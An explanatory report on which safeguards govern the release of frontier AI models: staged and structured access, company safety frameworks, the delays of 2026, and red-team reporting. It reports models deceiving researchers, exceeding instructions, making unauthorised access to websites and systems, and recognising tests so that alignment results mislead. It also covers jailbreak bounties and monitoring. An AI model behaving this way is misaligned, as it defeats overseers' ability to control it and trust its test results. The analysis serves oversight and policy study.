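# Which safeguards for frontier AI models operate at the moment of release

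## What is a release, and when does a safeguard govern it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few other companies train such models, and most people use them through products such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. A model that helps programmers find flaws in their own software can also help intruders find flaws in other people's, so developers add safeguards. Company documents and government statements often mention five: contract terms that forbid certain uses, limits on who gets access, early testing by outsiders, published reports on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model do harm or to defeat its protections), and monitoring of how people use the model after launch.

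The safeguards act at different moments, and the most important moment is the release, when people outside the developer first get to use a model or obtain its weights (the numbers that make it work). Legal definitions of release vary. Before release, the developer can change its mind with little harm to anyone but itself. Afterwards, other people rely on the model, some of them may misuse it, and in some cases they hold copies that nobody can take back.

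### From training to withdrawal

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides a model's life into six stages. Developers collect and clean data, pre-train a base model on it, refine that model with further training, build it into a system with an interface and filters, deploy the system, and then monitor and update it. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In practice the stages overlap. Developers usually alternate between refining a model and testing it, so their own red-teamers can start work before the model is finished.

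Next, the developer often uses the model inside the company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that develops it. It predicted that the most advanced systems would appear there first, because a model that can do the work of AI researchers automates a developer's scarcest and most valuable labour. Internal deployment is not a release, but it still carries risks. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) lists leaks, theft and harm during internal use among the dangers of merely having a high-risk model. The developer sets any access limits or monitoring at this stage and applies them to its own staff, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes outside oversight as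 limited. Some models may never go beyond this stage. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI had come to doubt whether models they already had were safe to release.

Once a developer has a version worth showing, it invites security firms, academics or government testers to probe the model for dangerous abilities and try to get around its protections. These testers are not yet using the model for their own business, so their access counts as pre-release testing, not a release. The developer draws on their findings and those of its own red team to write the system card, which reports the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

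Access limits and contract terms are most useful in a limited release, in which only chosen users get the model. These users are often trusted partners, organisations that receive access before or instead of the general public. A general release opens the model to anyone who signs up or pays. Many developers put several steps between the two. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) quotes Google's account of its process, which starts with internal testing, moves to trusted outside testers, then to a small share of users, and may add countries and languages in phases. Seven developers disclosed their release stages to the index.

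The developer can monitor customers from the first one onward, for as long as it runs the model. If it finds a problem, it can tighten the filters, close accounts, or replace or withdraw the model. This sequence fits AI agents less well. An agent carries out long chains of actions in the world with little supervision, and according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), tests before deployment are a poor guide to how it behaves when running. Safety then depends more on what the developer can still do after the release.

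### Served models and published weights

How much the developer can still do after release depends mainly on where the model runs. When a developer serves a model, the weights stay on computers it controls, and users send requests through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests too. When a developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download it and run it at home or in a rented data centre.

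Every request to a served model passes through the developer's systems, so the developer can add a new classifier (a separate, smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks or flags the dangerous ones) overnight, and the change reaches every user at once. The developer can also replace the model itself. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of current models, cautions that a served model's name does not guarantee fixed weights, and reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced the service behind one name while keeping the name. The ability to make such changes is useful for safeguards, but it also means that testers' results may describe a model that is no longer served.

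None of this is possible once weights are published. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which puts off casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded a copy can keep it, alter it and pass it on, so the decision to publish is final. Users can also ignore a fix, or train the model further on harmful examples until it stops refusing. There are still good reasons to publish weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits open-weight models with letting poorer institutions build on work they could never afford, and with letting people keep sensitive data on their own machines.

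Withdrawing a served model prevents only future use. The developer cannot recover an attack program that the model has already written, or the answers that a rival has collected to train its own model, a technique known as distillation.

Some models go through both kinds of release. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, launched Kimi K3 as a served product in July 2026 and published the weights later. Between those dates, Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model.

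### Three roles and four questions

A safeguard can inform a release decision by giving evidence to the people who make it, govern the release by delaying, narrowing or preventing it, or act afterwards on a model that people are already using. If the opposite result from a safeguard would still have led to the model's release on the same day to the same people, the safeguard at most informed the decision.

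A safeguard's role depends more on the arrangement around it than on the technique. A red-team finding does not by itself oblige anyone to act, but it carries weight if the developer has promised in advance to act on it. Developers usually make that promise in a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities require which protections and who decides. Under the UK government's list of practices, a company sets risk thresholds beforehand, commits to specific protections at each one, and prepares to pause if it reaches a threshold without them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that if the remaining risk is still too high, the developer should add protections and reassess the model, halt deployment, or recall a model already on the market. They also found that some companies treat their thresholds as a reason not to release,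 while others treat them as a trigger for extra protections.

Four questions bring out the differences between safeguards:

- When does it act?
- On what evidence does it rest?
- Whom does it bind?
- Can its effect be undone, either by a developer that changes its mind or by a user who strips the protection out?

A hypothetical company has trained a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software, and plans to serve it to the public on 1 March. In January, a university lab invited to test the model discovers that it will write a working attack if the user splits the request into small, innocent-looking steps. Before any general release, the company's safety framework requires a classifier that catches such requests, and the classifier is not ready. So the company moves the general release to 1 May. On 1 March it gives access only to the security teams of thirty hospitals and banks,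 which sign a contract not to use the model against other people's systems.

| Safeguard | When does it act? | On what evidence? | Whom does it bind? | Can its effect be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early test by the lab | January | The lab's own attacks on the model | Nobody | A new version of the model can make the finding obsolete |
| Red-team report | 1 March, in the system card | The lab's tests and the company's own | Nobody | The company can revise it |
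| Access limit | 1 March to 1 May | The lab's finding, measured against the framework | The company, by its own policy, and everyone not on the list | Yes, the company can widen or shorten the list on any day |
| Contract terms | From signature | Signs of a breach, if any come to light | The thirty customers | The company can end the contract but not reverse an attack |
| Monitoring | From the first customer's first request | Logs of requests and answers | Every user of the served model | The company can block or restore an account, but harm already done remains |

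Only the access limit governed this release. It delayed public access by two months and limited the first group of users to thirty. The lab's test provided the reason for the limit, but under a framework without the classifier rule, the same finding might only have been a paragraph in the system card. Customers learned from the report about a decision the company had already made, and the contract and monitoring applied to a model that was already out. The company also wrote the rule that held it back, so it could change that rule.

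If the company had published the weights on 1 March instead, the list of thirty would have no effect, because anyone could download the model. The company would have no logs to watch. A licence would replace the contract, and a stranger could ignore it. Any user with some skill could run the model without the classifier. The January test would be the same but would matter much more, because the company would have no later chance to act on what it had missed. Relying so heavily on the test is worrying because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that performance in tests before deployment does not reliably predict risk in real use, and that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use.

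### How developers came to release in stages

In February 2019, OpenAI made the first well-known attempt to hold back a language model. It announced GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (weights) and could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject, but declined to publish the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation and automated spam among the likely abuses. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model.

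OpenAI then released the model in stages, as *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes. The company published a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model nine months after the announcement. Meanwhile, it made agreements with four research institutions to study misuse, detection and bias in the models, under a non-commercial contract, through a secure interface, or both. Its staff also watched online forums for signs of abuse and found talk of misuse, mostly from people with little technical skill, but no working tools.

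Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91 and the next size down scored 6.72, and this small gap made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full model. OpenAI published it even though a centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremist groups could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda.

By the test above, the staging governed the release because it delayed the full model by nine months, but it bound only OpenAI. Students in Germany and the United States reproduced GPT-2 independently. One of them decided not to publish, but another group did. Other developers released larger models before OpenAI reached its last stage. OpenAI also could not reverse any stage, because it was releasing the weights. The lack of visible misuse on forums was weak evidence of safety, as Solaiman and colleagues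 acknowledged, because the most capable abusers, such as states, are the hardest to observe.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) treats this irreversibility as the main problem. A model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use. Developers had been asking which information to share, but Shevlane argued that no amount is right, because users with too little can't run the model and users with enough to run it can do anything they like with it. For example, Microsoft researchers worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text, but users could find substitutes online. Structured access means letting people use the tool without giving them the information, normally by serving the model. The developer then controls how people use the model, stops them from modifying or copying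 it, and can withdraw a capability that proves harmful. GPT-3, which OpenAI served to approved users, was an early example. Shevlane did not count GPT-2, because OpenAI had only chosen which files to give away.

The obvious objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in the companies. Shevlane answers that publishing weights does not spread that power either, because it leaves each user free to do as they wish but gives them no say over what others do. To share the power, governments or independent bodies would have to help set the rules of access. This seems right, but it means that structured access on its own leaves the decision with the developer.

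Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, divided release into six levels instead of just open and closed: fully closed, staged, hosted (through an app or website), API access, downloadable, and fully open with data and code. The more open the release, the better outsiders can study the model and the less the developer can control it. A model can become more open sooner than its developer planned. Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion and meant to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguished availability from access, which also depends on whether people have the computing power and skill to use the model.

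OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size, but developers now tend to stage releases by user. In June 2026 Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general release and gave Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* explains that the two are the same underlying model, with fewer safeguards on the restricted version. Anthropic repeated the split in September with version 5.1, and OpenAI had by then adopted a similar scheme for its models with strong hacking skills, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

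## Who inside a company can stop a release, and has anyone done so?

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI held back GPT-2, each developer was deciding about its own model, so it matters who within the company can refuse a release and on what grounds. Companies set this out in their safety frameworks. In autumn 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic held back models they had planned to launch, so the written rules can be compared with what the companies did.

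### From a threshold to a signature

A safety framework begins with capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model much more dangerous. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four. The lowest covers a model that could significantly help people with ordinary undergraduate science training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The next covers a model that could replace the specialists, perhaps a few hundred in the world, whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of that kind. The third covers models that have access to sensitive systems and could sabotage them unnoticed. The last covers models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, especially in AI.

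The company then has to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is often the weakest step, because no test can show whether a model could replace a research department. Anthropic treats the automation threshold as crossed if its models could do the work of all its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost (within a factor of five), or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or looks set to double, plausibly because AI is doing the research. If computing power and better methods together normally multiply a model's effective scale by nine in a year, doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one and multiply effective scale by 81. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier form of this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company liked.

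The framework sets out the protections a model needs if it crosses a threshold. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, is an example. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that the model had done better than its predecessors, in internal tests, at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. Anthropic therefore launched it with ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections, which combined classifiers aimed at weapons questions with stronger security against theft of the weights. The framework changed what the public could get from the model but did not stop its general release.

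In the final step, someone weighs the evidence and decides whether to approve the release. If the protections are not ready, the company is supposed to delay it. This step allows a framework to govern a release.

### Who signs, and who can overrule them

At Anthropic, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both approve a release. The officer is a member of staff who runs the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and approves decisions to develop or deploy models. The policy has no rule for what happens if the two disagree. They also approve the Risk Report, which describes the dangers of all the company's public models and some internal ones, and then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. The board and the trust usually learn of the decision after the two executives have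 made it.

The one exception is when a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead is that its models add little to the risk that rivals already create, which it calls a marginal risk analysis. The board and the trust must then both approve the report. This gives the trust a veto, but only over reports that rely heavily on this argument, and the executives write those reports.

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each model launch. If it launches a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public, it must produce a separate analysis of that model. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report if the trust requests one, or if the report covers models past the automation threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewer has 30 days to respond, but under the current rules the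 executives need not wait.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests and protections and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or an appointee then decides, and may accept the remaining risk. The board can reverse that decision. In September 2024 OpenAI also gave the board's Safety and Security Committee the authority to delay a launch until the company has dealt with the committee's concerns. Of the three companies, OpenAI gives its directors the clearest formal power to overrule management, but they depend on management for most of what they know about a model.

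Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework twice in 2025. Under the framework, once a model reaches a threshold called a critical capability level, an internal governance body must accept a safety case before general release. A safety case is a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The February 2025 version gave three councils as examples of such a body, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council.

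| Company and framework | Who decides | Who can overrule them | If protections are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody routinely; the board and the trust must approve a case that leans on rivals' risks | Delay is compulsory in two situations involving rivals, and otherwise up to the company |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The board | A model with "High" capability must not launch |
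| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 | An internal governance body | No set procedure | No general release until that body accepts the safety case |

All these people work for the company or sit on its governing bodies. A framework binds them only as far as they, or colleagues who can remove them, choose to follow it.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks quantified the risk the company would tolerate, and almost none specified the capability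 at which it would pause development.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes the *AI Safety Index*, in which a panel of experts gives companies letter grades. In December 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The grades cover each company's safety work as a whole, including much that has nothing to do with its framework. Both exercises assess documents and disclosures, so their marks don't prove whether a company would launch a dangerous model or hold it back. Both also came before the largest rewrite of any of these frameworks.

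### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In its first policy, of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI). The commitment did not depend on what other developers did. Anthropic relaxed many details when it rewrote the policy in October 2024, but reaffirmed its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

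Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. The policy now has two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, such as keeping its weapons classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it deployed. The second contains what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Anthropic recommends the second list to everyone, including itself, but says it cannot commit to following it alone. New Frontier Safety Roadmaps set public goals for safety work. Anthropic says it will grade itself against these goals, but that they are not hard commitments.

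An appendix still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the automation threshold, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks. In the second, every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that strong argument. Anthropic must then match their protections before it proceeds. If just one competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to catch up but no delay.

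Neither situation looks likely in a close race. Amodei has written that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that nobody else was near. It also could not easily show that every competitor had strong protections, since it knows little about what they do in private. The obligation to delay therefore probably lapses when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is also when commercial pressure is greatest.

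Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. The total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also came to find fixed lists of future protections too rigid. It was blunter in a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

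In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Mowshowitz also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made those commitments, argued for the change. Karnofsky considers making specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. Looser policies can still influence regulation. GovAI notes that company frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, and regulators can borrow a good practice even if the company that invented it never bound itself to follow it.

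The collective action argument is serious, but Anthropic could have raised it in 2023 and made the original promise conditional on its rivals' behaviour. People who relied on the unconditional promise had reason to feel misled. Anthropic also concedes in the new policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it removed the promise before it faced a case where keeping it would do harm.

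Anthropic did add some checks. It shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, lets staff report breaches anonymously, and commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. In April 2026 it gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. It also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. This freedom mattered later in the year, although nobody outside the company can demand that Anthropic use it.

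### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna a couple of weeks later. It planned an October release for GPT-6.1 Astra, which was meant to be much better at working without human help. On 28 September it confirmed that it was holding the model back.

The tests showed that the model misbehaved even when nobody was trying to misuse it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend, and told reporters that it "didn't quite meet the bar". *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that it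 had tried to deceive OpenAI's own researchers. The model had also become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh the usefulness of that persistence against the unauthorised behaviour.

These faults probably came from the same persistence that made the model appealing. An agent that keeps trying finishes more work than one that gives up at the first obstacle, but it will sometimes get around a restriction that its user never meant it to bypass. The previous week, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions outside the laboratory, including by entering government websites without permission.

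Reports differ on whether OpenAI delayed the model or cancelled it. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) describes a delay. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model, and that the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, said the company had scrapped the October launch. Both accounts could be true, because a developer can drop one version for good, retrain it, and sell the result under a new number. Customers then experience a delay, and the version that failed is never released. In the meantime, OpenAI's customers had GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old.

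Who made the decision is less clear. Jain spoke for the company, and the Associated Press traced the decision to concerns among OpenAI's researchers but named no committee or executive. Under the 2025 framework, chief executive Sam Altman or a delegate would make the decision on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. But the framework's thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself, not deceiving researchers or exceeding instructions. OpenAI may therefore have chosen to stop the model when its written thresholds did not require it.

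The decision did determine whether the model was released, since OpenAI would presumably have released it to customers in October if it had done well on the alignment tests. The decision rested on the company's own tests, bound only OpenAI, and could have been reversed by the people who made it. Jackson credits OpenAI with taking its duty seriously but finds it worrying that the choice was the company's to make, since a private firm should not decide whether its own potentially dangerous product reaches the public. That objection would apply even if every such decision were correct.

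### Anthropic's three delays

Anthropic had already slowed some work over the summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company had moved teams to security work and required each to meet set criteria before it resumed its previous work. On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argued that the industry had to slow down enough to get safely through a "most treacherous stretch of the journey". It also disclosed three delays, which much of the coverage treated as one.

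Anthropic's six-week delay was to the start of pretraining for its next generation of models. It moved the start from November to January, mainly because it had decided that it could not yet align the models or protect their weights well enough. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident lay behind the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Headlines that described a six-week delay to a release were wrong, because there was no finished model to release in November. The late start will presumably push back the eventual launch.

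*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had, in a separate decision, "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" because its misuse classifiers fell short. The pause delayed some launches and was to last until the classifiers met the standard that Anthropic believed more capable models required. This is close to how a framework is supposed to work, but Amodei described the pause as a result of the company's general approach and tied it to what Anthropic believed was needed, not to a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

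In the third delay, Anthropic postponed full internal deployment of a frontier model and limited its use by staff while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. A hold on release, such as OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, protects the public, but a model that exceeds its instructions can also do damage inside the company that built it, where it may have access to source code and to the training of its successors. Limits on internal use can reduce that risk.

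Amodei also announced that after training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for internal research on making later models more capable. The wait is an experiment, meant as a small first step towards limiting how fast AI can improve itself. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators access to its models similar to what employees have.

### Can a company be held to rules it can rewrite?

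One objection is that a company will change its rules when they start to cost money. Anthropic's history partly supports this. During the policy's first year, the company finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It reported the lapse itself, judged the risk minimal, and extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. Another set of tests had not been designed to show the required safety margin, and the new policy dropped that requirement too, because the science could not yet support it.

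In May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model had to meet. The standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal the weights. Anthropic argued that few people fit that description, and that a bioweapon was more likely to come from a user who had defeated the classifiers than from a stolen model. This may well be right, and the other changes had sensible explanations too. Still, the company repeatedly loosened its requirements, in this case just before a launch that had to meet them.

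The delays of 2026 are the best evidence on the other side, though they fit poorly with the reasoning behind version 3.0. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because stopping alone might make the world less safe, and nine months later it delayed its next model on its own initiative. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given how close the competitors are. In the months before the essay, Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to work on safety and security, and it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These moves are hard to dismiss as publicity, because engineers who are strengthening monitoring are not making the next product. Amodei has also cited earlier sacrifices. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that he said Anthropic had held back Mythos for four months, a decision it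 made outside its framework.

It is harder to judge how much the delays hurt the companies. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading proves little, but it gives no sign that investors punished the company. There was also pressure to be cautious. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its market debut, and a coalition had just declared that it was not a safe AI laboratory. OpenAI made its announcement the day before technology executives were due to meet President Trump, when companies were already under pressure over the misuse of their models. For both companies, launching a model that then misbehaved in public might have done more harm than waiting.

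Competition had also eased a little. By September both companies were pausing some training and releases, and both had signed a joint letter on pacing the frontier, although Axios noted that neither was stopping. A company gives up less by waiting when its closest rival is also waiting. Neither case shows what would happen if a delay lasted a year, or if a competitor with weaker protections were taking the company's customers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a similarly mixed assessment of Anthropic's record, writing that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances.

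Companies do stop releases, and did so in 2026 at some disadvantage to themselves, so the strong form of the objection is wrong. But public accounts suggest that the people in charge made these decisions on their own judgement, at OpenAI because of faults that its published thresholds did not cover, and at Anthropic to meet a higher standard than the one it already had. Relying on judgement lets them respond to dangers that nobody thought to write down, but it gives outsiders nothing to hold a company to when the same people decide that a launch should go ahead.

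Amodei favours legislation that could block companies from training and deploying new models until matching safeguards exist. He has suggested that CAISSI, the US Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, could decide when a pause is warranted. He also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, at least four times as long as the wait Anthropic has agreed to try on its own.

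## Do red-team reports shape the decision or only describe it?

Red-team findings can change a release even when the published report comes too late to do so. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra based on the results of its own tests, and developers get much of this kind of evidence from red-teaming. The public usually reads about it in a system card that comes out on launch day or later, after the company has decided.

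### What a red-team exercise produces

Red-teamers start from a threat, meaning a particular kind of attacker with a particular aim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company gave only to selected partners, describes two threats for chemical and biological weapons. One is a science graduate who wants to make a known weapon, and the other is an expert-backed team that wants to develop a new one. These match the two weapons thresholds in the company's policy. The choice of threat matters because a clear summary of published research might help the graduate a great deal but the team hardly at all.

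The testers also need to choose which version of the model to test. Developers save snapshots during training and often keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Attacks on the helpful-only version show what the model can do, while attacks on the finished product show how much of that a user can still get despite the safeguards. Anthropic ran its automated weapons tests on several snapshots of Mythos Preview and on a helpful-only version, and reported the highest score for each test. Expert red-teaming and trials with human participants take longer, so Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only snapshot for those. It then compared automated scores to argue that this snapshot was about as capable as the finished model.

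Testing without safeguards can itself cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards, gained access to real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because of a mistake in the set-up of an outside firm's test environment. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

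A report should also state how hard the red team tried. Anthropic runs a bug bounty in which hundreds of outsiders look for jailbreaks (ways around a model's protections). In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that could find as many serious jailbreaks of its weapons classifiers as all the participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. If automation can now match hundreds of people, a few testers finding nothing in a week provides only weak reassurance.

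If 300 red-team attempts to get past a classifier all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence, assuming the attempts are independent). At that rate, an attacker who tried 300 times would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once.

Finally, someone has to turn the results into a judgement. In one trial for Mythos Preview, people wrote a laboratory protocol for a difficult but already published virus. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos* that the typical plan had about ten critical failures in the control group, five with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and four with Mythos Preview. A single critical failure is enough to ruin a plan. Mowshowitz estimates that an average of four would still leave about a 2% chance of success, which is the chance of no failures if they occur independently and at random ($e^{-4} \approx 0.018$). If some of the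 failures happen every time, the chance is zero. We can't tell from the average alone which assumption is right, and the two would justify quite different precautions.

### The limits of the Mythos Preview card

At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how the new model changes the company's overall risk assessment. With Mythos Preview, this work began well before the public knew about the model. Anthropic first gave staff an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour alignment review. It had never before held such a review ahead of wide internal use. Its testers then found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. These findings led Anthropic to limit the release, and it published the system card on 7 April.

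So the findings shaped the decision, and the card described it. According to a footnote in the card, the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to withhold the model. Mowshowitz finds it alarming that the policy did not identify the danger, and concludes that outsiders have to trust Anthropic to act sensibly whether or not its rules require it.

Anthropic was fairly open about how weak some of its evidence had become. Mythos Preview had saturated many of the company's most objective tests, scoring so close to the top that they could no longer measure further improvement. A low score on a test that is easier than the real task is good evidence that a model can't do the real task, but a high score doesn't prove that it can. When a model saturates such a test, the developer loses its best reason for confidence in the model's safety and learns little about how dangerous the model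 is. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from evaluations of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Without these tests, Anthropic relied more on performance trends, which it called noisy and backward-looking, and on staff reports, which it called subjective. In a survey, technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Anthropic calculated that AI would have to raise productivity by roughly ten times as much to double the overall pace of progress, the point at which its policy treats the automation threshold as crossed. The apparent margin is uncertain because the first number is based on guesses and the second depends on how the company models its own research. Anthropic concluded that the model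 had not crossed the threshold, but it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

Late in the process, Anthropic also found oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do and overestimating how well it could monitor the model by reading its written reasoning. Anthropic said it was not confident it had found every such problem. Readers of the card can't correct for the undiscovered errors because nobody knows how large they are.

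### When a model recognises the test

Models have become better at telling tests from real use, which is a particular problem for alignment tests. In these tests, evaluators put a model in a situation where it could deceive someone or exceed its instructions, and record what it does. If the model behaves well because it has detected the test, the result is a poor guide to how it will behave with customers.

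Researchers can count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but it may have suspicions it doesn't write down. They can also look inside the model for patterns of activity that accompany such suspicion, suppress them, and run the test again. Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model said it might be in a test in about 13% of its automated test conversations, and it misbehaved somewhat more often when the patterns were suppressed. Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Mythos Preview, and also looked for signs during training that the model was thinking about how its work would be graded without saying so.

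OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI, found a similar effect in 2025 when they trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert rule-breaking. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often about being tested, and such reasoning itself reduced covert behaviour, so some of the improvement may disappear outside of tests.

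Anthropic and Mowshowitz disagree about how much test recognition weakens a safety case. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists as a limitation that test recognition may be more common than it believes, but argues that this only partly undermines its alignment assessments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, replies that the damage is much greater if the model really is dangerous. This seems right, because a model with something to hide has more reason to behave well when it recognizes a test, which makes a good result least reliable in the case the test exists to catch. In April, however, Mowshowitz had accepted that a severe problem would be hard to hide across so many different tests, and that a model would have to be much smarter than Mythos Preview to hide one deliberately.

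### Risk Reports and METR's reviews

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026. Unlike a system card, a Risk Report covers the company's models together. The second report came out on 14 August and described the situation as of 15 July.

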